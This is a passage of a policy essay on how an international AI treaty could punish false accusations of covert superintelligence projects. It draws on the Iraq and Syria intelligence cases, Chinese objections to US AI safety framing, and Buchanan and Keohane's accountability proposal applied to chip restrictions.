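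Now suppose that an earlier accusation has turned out to be false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the accuser is careful falls from 80 per cent to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.5}\approx 29\%.$$

After the mistake, the next accusation raises the estimated probability of a breach from 20 per cent to only 35 per cent. A council that acts only when a breach is more likely than not would have acted on the same accusation before the mistake, but it would not act now, even if the accused is guilty.

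In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. MPs still voted 285 to 272 against a motion preparing the way for military action, after Prime Minister David Cameron had admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. UN investigators later reported that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. Distrust of the intelligence was only part of the reason for the vote, because many MPs also feared another long war.

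A powerful state that has lost credibility can still use force, but it will have more trouble organising a chip embargo, which needs partners. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that the failure in Iraq would all but rule out similar preventive wars. That prediction was too strong, since the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, although most of its allies did not take part.

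### When the accused closes the door

Penalties can end other states' inspection access, as the bombing of Iran did. Suppose inspectors are counting two million declared chips in a country when a rival penalises it over 10,000 missing ones. If the government expels the inspectors, other states can no longer monitor the two million chips, 200 times the number in dispute. An innocent government might also expel them, because it was penalised despite opening its data centres.

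A state may also withdraw access because it thinks inspectors are helping its enemies. Iraq had long accused UN inspectors of spying, and after American and British bombing in December 1998, it kept them out for almost four years. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders.

China has some reason to expect the same from AI talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* raises the possibility that after a major AI security incident China would shut others out instead of telling them what had happened, as the podcast says it did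 over Covid-19.

### China's fear of containment

Chinese officials publicly accept that AI needs controls, but they object to the possibility that the United States will use safety as a reason to hold China back. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, said on 17 July that AI must always remain under human control. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He also asked for a framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. A penalty that American officials imposed based on secret American evidence would be hard to reconcile with these positions.

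Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was blunter, saying on 30 August that the United States must first prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It added that all participants must jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". The account often signals official thinking, but the post is not a negotiating position.

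Two weeks later Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development. He wanted cooperation with China, but also continued restrictions on its access to advanced chips. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes the state-run Global Times calling his essay a "Cold War playbook". Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* says Amodei expected his measures, if carried out well, to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years, so Chinese readers could see the connection between safety and American advantage in his own argument.

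Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the same newspaper that such restrictions could have legitimate security grounds, but would easily become competition policy if they were judged by whether they slowed Chinese progress. Other states could use this distinction to judge an accuser's motives. If inspectors find a bitcoin mine in the hall and the accuser still won't sell chips, or if it ignores an identical gap in a friendly country's register, it probably wanted more than compliance.

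Academics and analysts close to the Chinese state raise two further objections. Dong, also at Tsinghua, argues that safety terms have also served as tools of industrial policy, partly because American institutions write most of the standards that American companies use to classify their own models. Li, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, warns against turning safety standards into weapons or tools of rival blocs. Li Yan works at a state-linked institute, and she does not consider cutting a rival's supply chain to be healthy competition. That view would rule out chip restrictions, the main sanction available short of freezing assets.

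The American and Chinese governments may mean different things by a "dangerous" project. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), Americans worry about a catastrophe for humanity, while China worries about specific harms from AI in use. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Beijing could therefore accept every fact in an accusation and still not be persuaded that the project is dangerous.

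A government planning to cheat would also have reason to make these complaints, so they are poor evidence of innocence or guilt. China demands equal rules, but only five of its ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the consultancy Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. An accuser that wants Chinese cooperation still has to answer the complaints, and it could start by accepting the same audits and penalties.

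### Governments outside the two camps

Most countries have no prospect of building superintelligence soon, but sanctions would affect them as chip buyers, and an embargo might need their help. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world and exempted a small group of close allies. Poland and many other EU members faced caps, although nobody had accused them of anything. The European Commission objected that buyers in the EU were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May, the Trump administration dropped the rule.

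MIRI's plan to deny chips to countries outside its treaty would probably meet similar resistance. A country that stayed out because it distrusted inspectors or couldn't afford the paperwork would be treated the same as one that was hiding something. The plan at least offers supervised computing power to any country that joins, which the American rule did not.

China is offering these countries another organization to join. In July, 29 of them, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Signing doesn't prove that a government objects to sanctions, since Xi also promised developing countries training places and technical help. But four months later the United States began requiring licences for chip exports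 to Indonesia, and Indonesian officials will remember that requirement if the United States ever asks them to join an embargo.

Countries outside the great powers sometimes support coercion. In 2009 the UN General Assembly debated the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states may act through the Security Council when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. India, Indonesia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa defended it, as Buchanan and Keohane recount, while China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were cautious about intervention without consent. The version they debated covered only four kinds of atrocity. A treaty with a short, exact list of AI breaches might get similar support, but "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence is a much vaguer standard.

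Bharath Reddy, an analyst at an Indian think tank, argues in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that the US and China won't agree to restrain AI capabilities, and that reporting incidents to each other is the most feasible step. Incident reporting would do little harm to legitimacy because it would penalize nobody.

### Making accusers answer for their mistakes

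*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004), published a year after the invasion of Iraq, proposed a way to allow preventive war while discouraging false claims. A state that wanted to attack would first contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the case afterwards. If that body found the state's claims inaccurate or its force disproportionate, the state would face sanctions. Governments that had wrongly opposed action would also face sanctions. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

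The UN Charter requires much less of a state that claims self-defence. The state must report its action to the Security Council, but it writes the report itself, and the Charter sets no penalty for an inadequate one.

A penalty would matter most for a rival that gains from a false accusation. Let $A$ be what the accuser gains by acting if the accused is guilty, $R$ what it gains if the accused is innocent, and $F$ the penalty for being wrong. If $F$ is larger than $R$, the accuser benefits from acting only when the probability of guilt is above

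$$\frac{F-R}{A+F-R}.$$

With $A$ at 10, $R$ at 5 and no penalty, the rival gains from acting on any suspicion. A penalty of 45 would make it wait until it was 80 per cent sure.

Accountability would also make it easier to find partners. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid roughly 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. When they wrote, the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 Iraq War, which the Council had not approved.

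The table applies the proposal to the invented case. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about war, but an AI treaty could use the same steps for chip restrictions.

| Step | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Contract | The accuser accepts a later review and deposits money to cover a possible penalty |
| Evidence beforehand | It shows the council the chip gap and the power load, and lets a few cleared officials read the engineer's account |
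| Positions on record | Each council member states how likely it thinks a breach is and whether it supports action |
| Independent review | Reviewers enter the hall and compare any AI chips with the missing serial numbers |
| Penalties | If it is a bitcoin mine, the accuser pays. If it is a hidden data centre, the states that blocked action pay |

An honest accuser that is 86 per cent sure will still be wrong about one time in seven, so a heavy fine for every error could discourage it from coming forward. One remedy, taken from forecasting, is to charge each state the square of the difference between the probability it stated and the outcome, counted as 1 for a breach and 0 for none. If there was no breach, a state that said 86 per cent would pay 0.74 units and one that said 99 per cent would pay 0.98. On average, each state pays least by stating the probability it believes. Every council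 member would have to give a figure, because cautious governments would otherwise abstain to avoid paying.

The review is harder for a covert AI project than for a war. An invader controls the territory and can let reviewers in, but after chip restrictions or an air strike, only the accused can do that. The treaty could waive the accuser's penalty if the accused kept reviewers out, but an accuser might then make a weak accusation, expecting the accused to refuse. An air strike could also destroy the hardware and the logs, leaving no way to tell who was right. The proposal therefore suits chip restrictions much better than bombing.

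### Whether a great power would pay, and whether there is time

Powerful states have often ignored rulings against them. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected the 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In November 2026, VOA reported that Donald Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

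Buchanan and Keohane anticipated that states might refuse to pay or veto the findings. States could deposit assets in advance, as in the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981. The Security Council could decide beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that nine of its 15 members could approve the findings without a veto. Both measures still require great powers to give up assets or the veto before they know who will need them.

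They might do so for small, fixed sums. After losing a trade dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States paid Brazil $300 million in 2014 to settle it and avoid retaliation. The United States and China would also each gain some protection from the other's false accusations. But neither seems at all likely to agree to pay for a mistaken air strike.

Whether there is time for a hearing before enforcement depends on the breach. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and eleven days later the United States showed the pictures to the Security Council. A hearing on that schedule could easily take place during a 290-day training run, but it would come too late for a three-day run at the limit in MIRI's draft. For such short runs, a treaty could let states suspend chip deliveries at once, with a hearing to follow within two weeks and the accuser still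 liable for any mistake. This would limit the damage from a false accusation, though it would not stop a project that already had its chips.

A hearing is not enough if the accuser faces no later penalty for being wrong. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council in February 2003, including the invented claim about mobile laboratories. Most members remained unconvinced, but the United States invaded six weeks later and never faced a formal review that could penalize it.

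*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputed the proposal's argument that preventive force could be justified in this way. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later turned against the coalition of democracies, writing in 2011 that China and Russia would probably see it as a military alliance against them, which could provoke a backlash and damage cooperation on other problems. A coalition of this kind for AI would confirm many of the fears the Chinese government has already stated.

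### When inaction does the damage

An enforcer can also lose legitimacy by being too careful. In 1935 the League of Nations found that Italy had broken its commitments by invading Ethiopia. The League followed its procedures and imposed sanctions, but left out oil. Italy annexed Ethiopia the following May, the League lifted the sanctions in July, and few governments relied on it for security again.

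Buchanan and Keohane think the Security Council's main problem is inaction, which contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people in Rwanda in 1994. They argue that an institution that keeps failing at its main task, obstructs others and has little prospect of improving can't claim to be the only body entitled to act. Other states may then try to build a better institution if it has a reasonable chance of working and the risks are low. An AI agency that waited for proof while a state finished a forbidden system would be open to the same argument, and the damage to its reputation might matter less than the harm the system caused.

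But everyone could see that people were dying in Rwanda, whereas a covert AI project can stay hidden. An agency that misses such a project may look successful for years, but if it mistakenly sanctions a bitcoin mine, the error will be in the newspapers within weeks. Officials who want to protect the agency's reputation will therefore tend to do too little. Penalties for states that wrongly block action would counter this tendency, though only after somebody had discovered the project.

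Buchanan and Keohane prefer an arrangement in which a democratic state chooses in advance who may intervene if violence overthrows its government. An AI version might let Brazil name five countries whose inspectors could enter any suspected site, and perhaps seize undeclared chips, without a Security Council vote. Brazil's consent would make these inspections and seizures more acceptable than if a rival had ordered them. But Buchanan and Keohane would let legitimate governments revoke their consent at will, so a government about to start a covert project could revoke it first. To prevent this, the AI version would need a notice period, like the one in MIRI's drafts.
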